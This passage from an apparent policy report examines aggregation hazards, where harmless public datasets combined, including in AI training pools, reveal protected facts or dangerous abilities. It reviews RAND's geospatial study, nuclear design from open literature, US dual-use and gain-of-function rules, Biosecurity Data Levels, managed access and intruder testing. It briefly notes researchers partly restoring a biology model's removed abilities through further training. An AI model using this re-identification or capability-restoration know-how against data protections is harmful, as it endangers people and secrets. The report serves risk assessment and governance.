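FERC has also used mosaic reasoning in a dispute over naming utilities that had broken cybersecurity rules. In 2019, its staff and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid proposed to publish the utilities' names, the rules they had broken and the penalties, while keeping most other details secret. They dropped the plan a year later. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020), the staff had concluded that even a name could create "tangible risks" when combined with other information available about the utility. Their new policy was to protect filings on such violations "in their entirety" (S&P Global,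 2020).

The staff had a point, because a utility's name on a list of offenders reveals more about its security than most facts do. But their argument has no obvious limit, which is the flaw David Pozen saw in the secrecy cases. The decision also prevents customers from finding out which utilities have broken the rules, so those utilities face less public pressure to improve.

### RAND's count

*Mapping the Risks* (2004), by the research organisation RAND, is the best attempt to measure how much public data would help an attacker. A US mapping agency commissioned it because federal offices had been hurriedly removing maps and other location data from their websites since 2001, with little guidance. RAND's researchers first worked out what an attacker would need to know, then searched more than 5,000 federal websites to see what was there.

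| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal programmes and offices with public location data | 465 |
| Datasets picked for a closer look | 629 |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% (at most 37) |
| Useful and also hard to find elsewhere | Under 1% (at most 6) |
| Essential to an attack | None |

The researchers picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to be sensitive, so the share among all federal datasets was probably even lower. Agencies had already withdrawn the few that were both useful and unique.

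RAND thought that most further restrictions would do little. So many companies, universities, local governments and private citizens provided location information that removing one federal copy would hardly hinder anyone. RAND found more than 300 such alternatives. Detailed information about the inside of a facility was much harder to find publicly, and an attacker would be more likely to get it by observing the site or from people who knew that type of facility. Attackers could also change their plans to suit what they knew, and a defender would have to close off every source.

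Restricting data can also harm people who rely on it. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, mentions boaters who need accurate charts and emergency crews who need current maps. RAND therefore recommended asking in turn whether a dataset is useful to an attacker, whether it is unique, and whether the benefit of restricting it outweighs the harm to everyone else.

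These questions work well for single datasets but poorly for combinations. In the two-coin example, each coin is useless on its own, so a reviewer would clear it at the first question and never reach the others. RAND's researchers knew about this gap. They left out of the study any new sensitive information that might come from integrating different sources, and they said their results did not rule out an attacker gaining more from several pieces together than from each separately. The 629 datasets they examined make 197,506 possible pairs.

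The study is also more than twenty years old. AI agents now make it easier to find an alternative source, which strengthens the case against restricting single public facts. They also make it easier to combine sources, and RAND has not measured what that adds.

### A dissertation made of public records

While RAND was doing its study, Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, was working on just such a combination, a map of American industries and the fibre-optic cables that connect them. *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld 2003), a front-page Washington Post story, reported that one professor had called the work "tedious and unimportant", but that government officials wanted to suppress it and companies wanted to seize it. Gorman got all his information from public internet sites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too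 Much*.

Gorman's maps are consistent with RAND's figures, because RAND assessed how much each dataset would help an attacker, while Gorman showed what a patient person could make from many of them. RAND also made an exception to its reassuring findings for information that reveals weak points that are neither obvious nor widely known. A map that overlays several networks might reveal such weak points even if none of the separate maps does.

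The danger of the combined map is harder to judge. Officials' alarm is evidence that they hadn't expected it, but nobody seems to have published a test of how much more the map would have helped an attacker than the separate records. Part of its value may have been the time it saved, as with the website that gathers fifty bus timetables. In *GMU Dissertation* (2005), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Gorman announced that his dissertation had become a slightly expanded book and predicted that it would be "anti-climactic".

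The official response also included using Gorman's work. George Mason University (2003) announced that a sponsored project on protecting critical infrastructure was extending it. A weakness has an advantage over other secrets because the network's owners can fix it once somebody shows it to them.

### The portal that closed

The attacks of 2001 led some agencies to take data down and others to pool it. Emergency officials had discovered that their maps disagreed. Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data* reports that two agencies' maps could place the same power plant a mile apart. The officials built a shared collection, Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD), which the Department of Homeland Security came to manage. Its public part, HIFLD Open, offered more than 500 map layers on subjects such as hospitals, schools,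 flood zones and energy.

The department closed HIFLD Open on 26 August 2025. According to Project Geospatial, the department said that hosting the site was no longer a priority for its mission. Project Geospatial reports no security reason, such as concern about the mosaic effect.

The closure would have been a weak precaution anyway. Most of the layers were still available from the agencies that made them, as NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025), a briefing for emergency planners, explained a month later. The Department of Homeland Security's *HIFLD OPEN GIS Data Index and Crosswalk* (2025) lists links to them. Some layers moved to the restricted half of the collection, where users need a federal sponsor and a signed agreement. But those layers had been public until then, and volunteers had downloaded the collection before it closed. Donnelly's *Federal GIS Data Saved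 and Archived* counts 415 layers in their public archive, which a civil society group has since used to build a new portal.

The closure mostly removed convenience, including for planners who had relied on one consistent map. At the briefing, a mapping manager for the city of New Orleans described using the collection to check the city's own records and coordinate with neighbouring parishes. A security review would have had to weigh these losses against any expected benefit. It would also have had to consider whether the danger came from pooling the layers or from a few individual layers, because closing a portal does little about a layer that remains public elsewhere.

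### Nuclear knowledge from open literature

In nuclear design, disclosing protected information is nearly the same as providing a dangerous capability, because that information is knowledge of how to make something. Two historical cases show how far people can get without access to secrets.

From 1964 to 1967, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The laboratory concluded that they had produced a credible design.

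In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. A federal judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine then published the article.

The experiment is the strongest historical evidence that harmless sources can add up to a secret in practice as well as in mathematics. It also weakens Arvin Quist's view that, when unclassified items reveal a secret together, one of them should have been classified. The physicists were much more than compilers, and by Quist's own standard they were experts who added something of substance. They had years of scientific training, knew what they were looking for, and could test an idea by calculation and drop it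 if it failed.

A model trained on the same literature would have the text, but the experiments on invented married couples show that it wouldn't necessarily draw the same conclusions from training alone. A language model that can write out its reasoning and run calculations is more like the physicists, and it would be unwise to assume that current models can't do similar work. But the experiment measured what skilled people could do, not how much the same information would help someone without their training, and producing a design is very different from building anything. The experiment also didn't show which public sources mattered, because nobody repeated it with one of them missing.

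Under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information counts as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The act might therefore apply to a model that a company trained entirely on public data. The *Progressive* case ended before an appeals court could decide whether the government may forbid a conclusion that someone has drawn from public sources, so that question remains open. The case also showed that an injunction can do little after a second publisher has released the same material, and the same would be true of a model with open weights.

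Officials can at least test a model for nuclear facts that they already protect. But only people with the right clearance can write the test or read the results, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

### When joining health and energy data helps

Pools that cross fields can be very useful. The US Department of Health and Human Services' emPOWER programme uses insurance claims to count how many people on Medicare (the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people) rely on electrically powered medical equipment such as ventilators. It publishes the counts by state, county and postal area.

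Hurricane planners need both health officials' claims data and utilities' outage forecasts to know who will be in danger and where the power will fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Data Terminations Will Make Hurricane Season More Deadly* (2026) describes how, before a hurricane, planners compare counts from the claims with the areas where they expect power cuts, then move generators into place and staff medical shelters.

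The programme protects individuals by masking small counts. If an area has between 1 and 10 such people, the public map shows 11, so an area with two people looks the same as one with nine. This masking always overstates the count, and 40 areas with two people each would appear to have 440 people in total instead of 80. For someone deciding how many generators to send, an overcount is better than a blank, which a hurried reader might take for zero.

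A reader can sometimes recover a masked count by subtracting the visible counts from an exact total, as with the gardening club's pumpkin growers, so a publisher that masks small counts has to blur the totals too. Even then, the regional pattern stays visible, because the map is meant to show it.

During an emergency, authorised health departments can ask for names and addresses to check on people. The programme offers the same information at different levels of detail to users with different needs. Its designers knew why they were joining the data and could choose the level of detail to suit that purpose. That choice is much harder for a developer who trains a general-purpose model on health and energy data, with no single use in mind.

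### What different fields have in common

A hospital's records and a utility's records usually both include places and dates. These can connect the two sets of records even though they have no patient or machine in common and so can't be linked by name.

Suppose a country has 1,000 villages, and one is secretly rehearsing a festival. Library records show unusual borrowing of costume books in 20 villages, and bus records show extra evening passengers in 20 villages. The festival village is on both lists, and the other names are there by chance. On average, only about 0.4 other villages (19 × 19 ÷ 999) would be on both lists, so anyone who compares them has nearly found the festival village.

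Now suppose that the library and the bus company report only by district, with 50 villages in each.

| Records available | Villages that could be hosting the festival, on average |
|---|---|
| One source, by village | 20 |
| Both sources, by village | 1.4 |
| One source, by district | about 650 |
| Both sources, by district | about 420 |

Less precise locations make each source less revealing, but they reduce what the sources reveal together far more. Adding the second source cuts the possibilities by a factor of about 14 with village records, but only by about a third with district records. Reducing precision is therefore a promising protection for pools that cross fields, though it also damages the useful joins, because a generator has to go to a particular town.

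Training doesn't necessarily involve this comparison, but the connection is easier to learn if a developer first merges the sources by place and date, because the facts then appear in the same training document.

### Warnings about the Genesis Mission

Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won't eliminate data boundaries* gives the plainest public warning about cross-field inference in the Genesis Mission. It is a commentary by James Urquhart, a technology executive at Kamiwaza AI who has a commercial interest in the subject. He supports the mission but expects it to increase what he calls mosaic risk, because it makes more data usable in more settings. In his hypothetical, a developer trains a model on health or environmental data with the names removed, and somebody later lets it analyse infrastructure data from the same regions. Each dataset complies with its own rules, but the model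 might infer "population-level vulnerabilities" that no rule covered.

Urquhart mainly recommends better *orchestration*, meaning software that controls how AI systems move between data, models and tasks and checks permission at each step. A company that sells AI infrastructure has an obvious reason to recommend this, but his argument deserves attention, partly because the mission's own data team shares the concern and has no software to sell.

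A review of the training data would miss the combination in his example, because the second dataset arrives after training, when someone uses the model. Urquhart describes how this can happen through a series of reasonable steps: a team approves a dataset for research, someone reuses the resulting model elsewhere, and an agent with permission to answer one question answers ten. Checking permission at each step would help only if the software compared each request with what the model had already learned. Urquhart reports no case in which any of this has happened.

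### No public demonstration

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a harmful cross-field result in a trained model. That would require showing that a model trained on sources from two fields revealed a protected fact, or gained a dangerous ability, and that models trained on either source alone did not. The closest published results each lack part of this. In the hidden-city experiment, the fact was harmless and all the clues were of one kind. The experiments on protein models came closer to measuring a dangerous ability, but only within biology.

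The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the hazard is rare. The experiment requires at least four models, and developers have little reason to pay for the three they won't use. A team that found a harmful result might decide not to publish it or might not be allowed to. Much of the Genesis Mission's data pooling also has not happened yet.

There is better evidence that harmful cross-field inferences are rare or hard to trigger. Developers have trained general-purpose language models on text from almost every field for years, and millions of people have asked those models questions. If such inferences were common and easy to trigger, someone would probably have reported a clear case by now. This argument is fairly strong for facts stated in public text. It is much weaker for the controlled health records and raw instrument data that scientific models may now learn from, because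 the earlier models were mostly not trained on them.

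## What existing reviews of data and research examine

Reviewers can examine a dataset before its release, an experiment before it starts, or a model before its use. Most existing rules cover datasets or experiments, but an aggregation hazard may not appear until someone has trained a model.

Suppose a dairy makes a prize cheese by a secret method that the government has agreed to protect. A developer trains a model on a geological agency's table of cave temperatures, a university's genomes of harmless cheese moulds, and food inspectors' records with the dairies' names removed. Each dataset had already passed whatever review applied to it, and none would have been enough alone to work out the method. The model trained on all three can explain how to make the cheese.

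### Open-data rules

The cave table would come under US open data rules. M-13-13, the 2013 memorandum from Burwell and colleagues, required agencies to consider what someone could learn by combining a dataset with all other publicly available information.

The same memorandum also made datasets easier to combine. It told agencies to publish data in the finest detail that was practical and lawful, and to describe each dataset's location, dates and links to other data so that users could see how datasets were related. This is good advice for making data useful, but it also helps anyone who wants to match records, so an agency that followed it closely had more combinations to worry about.

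Congress turned much of this policy into law in January 2019 with the Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act. The act requires agencies to keep their data in open formats, list all their datasets in a public inventory, and generally publish what they lawfully can. The Office of Management and Budget took six years to issue guidance on the act. That guidance, M-25-05, replaced the 2013 memorandum five days before the Biden administration ended and was still in effect the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025).

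*Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (M-25-05; Young, 2025) keeps the duty to consider the mosaic effect, including when data are combined with what other agencies have published. It lists law enforcement, as well as privacy and national security, among the interests to protect. Before any new release, an agency must also reassess the risk of identifying people, because that risk changes over time. But the guidance doesn't require an agency to recheck an old dataset when someone else publishes a new one. If the case for release is doubtful, "openness should prevail".

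These duties are poorly suited to a pool of datasets because they apply to a *data asset*, which must be a logical grouping of data. Collections of unrelated datasets don't qualify, nor do those with no discernible common theme. An agency could reasonably say that caves, moulds and food inspections have no common theme. A critic could answer that the guidance also accepts "a shared function or purpose", and that training one model is a purpose. The guidance doesn't settle this, probably because its drafters were thinking about what to list in a catalogue.

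A more serious gap is that the guidance requires the assessment only before *dissemination*, which it defines as distribution to someone outside the government, so sharing between agencies does not count. If the food inspectors gave their records to the Department of Energy for a training pool, the guidance would not require them to assess the combination, although privacy law might still restrict the transfer. Much of the pooling in the Genesis Mission is between agencies.

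The definition of an agency also excludes government laboratories that contractors run, including 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department itself is an agency and must list the data it controls, which may include some of these laboratories' data.

The guidance mentions AI mostly as a reason to publish data. When deciding which datasets to consider for release first, agencies may prioritize those used to develop or test AI systems.

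### How an agency could comply

The agency's chief data officer would lead the decision on releasing the cave table and would have to consult the people responsible for privacy, statistics and freedom of information. They could use general federal methods for assessing risk, such as a privacy impact assessment. Young doesn't prescribe a way to choose which other datasets to compare with the table, and the federal catalogue lists hundreds of thousands of them.

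A practical place to start is the inventory, where each entry has to include the name and definition of every variable in a dataset, even if the agency will never release the data. Staff could search the catalogue for datasets that share a field with the cave table, such as map coordinates or dates, and pick the closest matches. Someone who knows the protected fact could then try to work it out from the combined data. If that succeeded, the agency could replace exact coordinates with districts, publish the rest, and record why. This would fit the guidance that agencies should remove as little as possible.

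Such a search would be good at finding linkage, because linkage needs a shared field. It would probably miss an interaction between cave temperatures and mould genomes, which share no field. It would also miss state and company data that the catalogue leaves out, and datasets in national security systems, which agencies don't have to list. Agencies may also redact parts of the entries they do list.

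An agency that adds noise to data to protect people must also explain how users can get the original data, presumably through some controlled route. Agencies may apply the guidance differently. The Congressional Research Service asked how the Office of Management and Budget would monitor consistency, and suggested that Congress might want to check whether the guidance balances openness and risk well.

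### How dual-use review began

The mould genomes came from a laboratory, where the government reviews experiments. *Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The modern US system for reviewing it grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report from a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a microbe spread more easily. Its proposed system relied heavily on scientists to police themselves, through university committees that already reviewed genetic engineering. The government then created an advisory board of outside experts.

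It was sensible to review research one experiment at a time, because a biologist can describe a planned experiment in a few pages, and a committee can read them and ask for changes before the experiment begins.

In 2011 the board reviewed two finished experiments, in which teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. In December the board asked the journals to leave out important details. The following March it reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing them, and both appeared in 2012. Many people disagreed with one decision or the other, but the review came very late in either case.

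A policy in March 2012 moved the checks earlier by requiring federal agencies to screen projects they funded if the work involved any of 15 listed microbes and toxins and might produce one of seven effects. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a formal part in the review, and guidance in 2017 added a separate check for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In 2024 the government merged these rules into one policy with a longer list of microbes and toxins. The new policy encouraged but did not require institutions to watch for computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

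The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research (work that makes a biological agent more harmful or gives it new abilities) and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued that May and June to carry out the order. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

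### The position in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Proposed work that might fall into that category can still get funding, but an independent board must review the proposal first. The policy also bars life sciences research with certain foreign countries and institutions.

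Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older policies applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new one depends on the possible consequences of the work. This closes a loophole, since a dangerous experiment could involve an unlisted microbe. It also requires more judgement, because an experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts may disagree about what is trivial.

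The lead scientist makes the initial assessment and attests to it in writing. If the research may be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh its risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends the proposal to the independent board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was nothing to review. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences.

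The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, part of the US health department, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy defines prohibited research so broadly that it will make outbreaks harder to respond to, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

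The new system was still unfinished in early December 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to establish the board and until 17 November to send guidance to research institutions, but they do not seem to have announced either. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues, even for research the board might eventually approve, until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

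### Why a reviewer of one experiment would not see a pool

The 2026 policy covers research "with a biological agent", which it defines as something that can cause harm. Neither the university that sequenced harmless cheese moulds nor the developer who trained the model would have anything to submit. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves one of the restricted foreign countries or institutions. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make or modify a computer-designed agent.

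Putting the checkpoint there is reasonable because a design on a computer can't infect anyone, and reviewers can judge a specific laboratory proposal much more easily than a general-purpose model. But the checkpoint only covers people who ask for permission. Someone who wanted to cause harm would be very unlikely to submit a proposal, and by the time a proposal is reviewed, the model might be available to anyone. The checkpoint also does nothing about disclosure, which doesn't require a laboratory.

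Even if the policy covered computation, its reviewers would usually lack the information they need. A proposal describes one project and need not mention that another organisation will later combine the results with data from ten other laboratories, which the scientist may not know. The test also depends on what experts expect from the research under review, so if a danger comes only from combining two projects, experts who judge each separately can correctly answer "no" both times.

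Under the policy, reviewers can add up an experiment's effects on agriculture, energy, health care and other areas when deciding whether its consequences would be serious enough to matter. They have no similar instruction to add up what several experiments contribute to one model. The policy includes "informational" risks among those scientists should consider, so a conscientious scientist might raise the possibility that a dataset will end up in a training pool, but the policy contains no method for estimating the result.

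The administration will not bar funds for biology that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Instead, the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The group could notice that pooling datasets is a general problem, but monitoring a field is different from reviewing a particular model before its release.

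Another US proposal, a draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026), would cover many more hazards than the agency's current rules, which are about genetic engineering. It would still apply to laboratory research and not to AI models, and it addresses the danger that something will infect a worker or escape from the laboratory.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) would place the check after an experiment produces data and before a model trains on it. Bloomfield and colleagues would sort pathogen data by what an AI system could learn from it, then control access accordingly. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name.

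| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
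| 3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, with a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance, with a secure environment |

The rules would cover only newly created data, which makes them easier to enforce but limits what they can achieve. Because so many viral sequences are already public, the proposal would have the most effect on measurements of what viruses do, which are scarcer.

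Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write detailed rules specifying which virus families, characteristics and quantities of data belonged at each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board itself would review the most worrying cases. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

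Much of this design responds to complaints about older reviews. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. Because NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, Bloomfield and colleagues want a more neutral overseer. Their proposed rules would also cover private companies, whereas most US research rules apply only to institutions that take federal money.

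They also criticise earlier policies for asking scientists vague questions, such as whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own definitions have the same fault, because each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to help an AI system learn something. They acknowledge that the board would have to turn these phrases into objective rules, and that most of this work remains.

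The scheme depends on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data, so that a reviewer could look at a type of data and predict roughly what it will contribute. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models generalized broadly enough, and they note some evidence against the assumption. Several models already predict from sequences alone, without measurements, how well viruses will survive and spread.

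An aggregation hazard could break this assumption even without such impressive generalization, because the levels apply to each type of data separately. Suppose a model would learn nothing worrying from either of two types alone, but would from both together. Each type would belong at level 0, so both would stay unrestricted even though everyone had followed the rules. Accumulation could cause a similar problem if the board limited the quantity of data and ten laboratories each stayed just below the limit.

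The proposal includes one tool that could catch combinations. Data providers would monitor for unusual behaviour, which could include someone using an odd set of datasets together. Like the log searches once proposed for military databases, this could miss someone who gathers datasets slowly. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that providers don't yet know what normal use looks like. A provider that doesn't monitor level 0 data would have no logs in which to find combinations of those datasets.

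### Secure research environments

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a *secure research environment*, also called a trusted research environment, like the one that held the English health model Foresight. They send their programs to the data, and results can leave only after being checked. England's OpenSAFELY and Wales's SAIL Databank already run health research this way.

Many such environments organise their checks with the *Five Safes*, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics:

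- **Safe people:** Have the researchers had training, and has their institution signed an agreement?
- **Safe projects:** Is this a proper use of the data?
- **Safe data:** Does the environment hold only the detail that the project needs?
- **Safe settings:** Can anyone take the data out, or reach them from the internet?
- **Safe outputs:** Could the results reveal something they shouldn't?

When a project is reviewed, a researcher who wants to combine datasets normally has to say so, and the reviewer can ask what they might reveal together. If the cheese model's developer had applied to use the cave, mould and inspection datasets together, a reviewer who knew about the dairy's secret might have objected.

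Not every secure environment makes this check. The National Academies describe how the US All of Us programme instead issues researchers a kind of passport, based mainly on their credentials. Researchers take courses, pass an examination and agree to a code of conduct. They must publish a description of each new study, but they don't have to request access again. The main check is therefore on the person rather than the project, and a trustworthy person can still create a hazardous combination of datasets by accident.

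For AI, Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the output check from privacy to biosecurity and keep the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data inside the environment. The check is hard to do well because staff can look for small counts in a table but can't tell what a model can do by reading its weights, so they would have to test it. Training a large model also needs far more computing power than most of these environments have. They propose that Congress fund a suitable platform and that researchers pay to use it.

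A secure environment's controls also apply only inside it. If a researcher takes out an approved result and combines it with public data to train a model elsewhere, the original reviewers may never learn of it.

### Can anyone define risky data in advance?

The National Academies doubt that restricting data can work well, because nobody can tell in advance which data points will lead a model to dangerous predictions.

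The useful and harmful predictions may also depend on the same data. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry material into the body, and their designers want a model that predicts whether that virus will cause disease. A model that can do this has probably learned something about what makes a virus harmful, and nobody knows how to remove that knowledge while keeping the useful prediction.

The National Academies conclude that the main option left is to exclude "large swaths of data". That would hold back research, since the most competitive models start from enormous general collections. The Academies recommend investing in open, well-curated data and recording where the data came from and which models used it. These records would help someone find the affected models if a source later turned out to contribute to a hazard, though they wouldn't prevent the hazard.

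Supporters of data levels can reply that restricting a whole category of data is enough, without identifying individual data points. The experiments that excluded viral proteins partly support this reply, because the models lost ability on viruses and kept nearly all of it elsewhere. Data levels also keep the category available to science, since an approved vaccine designer could still train a model on all the data, including the restricted data, in a secure environment.

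The two sides agree on more than it seems. Bloomfield and colleagues never claim that anyone can separate what is harmful from what is useful within a category of data, and the National Academies don't deny that removing a whole category also removes the abilities a model would gain from it. They disagree partly about the burden of working in a secure environment, which may be minor for a large vaccine company but serious for a small laboratory.

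The deeper disagreement is about how large the restricted category of data has to be. If models' abilities depend closely on the specific data that produced them, a narrow category will be enough, and most biologists will never notice the rules. If models can gain the same abilities from other data, officials will have to keep widening the category, and would eventually withhold the large swaths of data that the National Academies warned about. Current evidence on viral proteins favours a narrow category, but it can't settle the question for the rest of biology.

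Aggregation hazards are difficult both for those who want to restrict more data and for those who want to leave it all open. If the danger comes from combining two ordinary types of data, the regulator would have to restrict at least one of them, and each may be valuable in hundreds of harmless projects. Leaving everything open would mean that somebody has to find the problem in the finished model.

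### Controlling tools instead of data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed *managed access* to biological AI tools. Under managed access, a developer leaves low-risk tools open to everyone and checks who wants to use the more capable ones and why. Approved users might send questions to the model over the internet without receiving its weights.

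The control suits pooled data mainly because it applies to the model itself, so nobody has to work out in advance which of the model's sources interact. If tests showed that the cheese model had learned the secret method, its developer could limit it to trusted users and leave the cave table and mould genomes open. The National Academies don't recommend the All of Us rules as a general template for governing data, but they think the programme shows how a developer could keep the data, the tool and its users inside one controlled system. They compare the result to "an access-controlled version of AlphaFold".

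Managed access fails if the developer doesn't know that the model needs it, so it depends on testing for the right abilities. It also requires the developer to keep the weights private, so it can't be used for open-weight models such as Genesis-Science-1. And if all the sources are public, somebody else can train a similar model and release it openly.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to control data partly because a rival would struggle to replace them. Computing power and programming help are becoming easier to get, but biological measurements still take money and expertise. They also think data controls could make open models safer. A developer can release a model that lacks a certain ability and worry less about outsiders restoring it if they can't get the data needed to do so. This works only for data that are not already public, and researchers have partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities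 by training it on viral sequences.

Data controls would therefore suit a scarce source that is worrying by itself, while tool controls would suit a model whose danger comes from combining common sources. Neither offers much protection against a determined competitor if all the data is public.

### The cost during outbreaks

Any restriction on pathogen data could slow the response to an epidemic. Scientists in China released the first genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and two days later Moderna and NIH had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. A 90-day review of the genome data would have been far too slow.

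Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but it is hard to know when an outbreak has become significant. When the Covid genome appeared, officials had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and a cautious official might have waited for more before lifting the restrictions. Under the proposal, a genome alone would usually be at level 1, where the controls are light, so registered vaccine designers might have lost very little time. Delays would matter more at level 3, which includes measurements of how variants escape immunity, because scientists need those measurements to decide whether to update a vaccine.

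Researchers also prepare for outbreaks by studying related viruses years in advance, when the rules still apply because there is no emergency. They could do this work in a secure environment if one exists and their laboratory can afford to use it.

Under the 2026 US policy on experiments, officials can request a faster review if the research responds directly to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The board then has up to 30 days, or less if national security requires it. That wait is reasonable when the experiment itself might be dangerous, but it would be much too long for sharing a genome.

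Lifting a restriction on data is also permanent in practice. Officials could reimpose the rules after the outbreak, but by then thousands of people would have copies of the data, and any developer could add it to a training pool.

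## How a pool could be assessed before and after training

No published procedure seems to cover the whole assessment of a pool, but statisticians, regulators and AI researchers have each developed parts of one. A reviewer could start with the checks that need only the data, because they take few resources and can prevent a mistake, and then test the trained model.

### Listing the sources

For each source, the reviewer records who collected it, who can already get it, what each field means, and which people, places and dates it covers. The record should also include what the developer knows about the foundation model's earlier training data, since a new source may combine with an old one.

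Comparing the entries shows where sources overlap. Two tables that both give postcodes and dates may be linkable, and events that several sources describe may be easier for the model to memorise. If the owners protected their data with differential privacy, the reviewer can also add up the privacy losses at this stage.

People can't check every combination of data, even within one census. When the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let people build their own tables from the 2021 census, it acknowledged that staff could not assess them all, so software applies fixed rules. For example, at least 20 people must fall outside a variable's most common category. The software checks each area separately, so the same table may be available for a city but not for a village. The rules are more cautious than a person would be, and ONS offers some of the blocked tables ready-made because staff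 have inspected them.

A developer could write similar rules for a pool, such as flagging any two sources that both give locations to the nearest street. Like a search for shared fields, these rules would find linkage but miss most interactions. Nobody has a comparable rule for what a model might learn to do.

### Asking people who know the subject

Experts can look for dangers that no rule describes. They can start from what an attacker would need to know, as RAND's researchers did with public maps. In the cheese example, someone who knows the dairy's secret could list the facts that together would reveal it, and colleagues could check whether the pool contains them all.

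The experts should examine the pool together. If a geologist clears the cave table, a geneticist clears the moulds and a food inspector clears the inspection records, they have only repeated the review of each source on its own. Their notes also need protection, because a list of which harmless datasets reveal a secret when combined is more useful to a thief than the datasets themselves.

This method can easily miss a weakness nobody suspects, like the five coffee machines on one fuse. Experts can also imagine a danger in almost anything, which was David Pozen's complaint about mosaic claims. The reviewer therefore needs some evidence that a feared combination works.

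### The motivated intruder test

In a *motivated intruder test*, a competent outsider tries to identify people from data that look anonymous. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. Examples of intruders include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies. An organisation can run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may know of data its own staff have overlooked.

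The guidance now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's tools, which makes sense because an agent can identify many pseudonymous forum users for a few dollars each. Organisations have to consider only what someone is reasonably likely to do, and a lucky guess doesn't count as a disclosure. The ICO expects the most caution before a public release, because an organisation can almost never take the data back. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025, so the details may change.

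*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test of this kind, which ONS ran on real tables from the 2011 census before publishing them. ONS had swapped some households between areas, so an intruder who found a lone person in a table could not be sure that the person lived there. The 18 intruders were staff and contractors. Each had about three and a half hours with tables for an area of their choice, a separate laptop with internet access, and up to £50 for paid websites. They made more than 50 claims to have found someone and stated how confident they were.

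| How sure the intruder was | Share of claims that were right |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 47% |
| 60% to 79% | 67% |
| 40% to 59% | 38% |
| 20% to 39% | 11% |
| Under 20% | None |

Overall, about 45% of the claims were right, which met the team's minimum standard that most claims should be wrong. The dip among the most confident claims may be due to chance, since each group was small. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves and their families but 36% about neighbours, and some who thought they had found themselves were mistaken. Only one claim started from information on the internet, and it was wrong.

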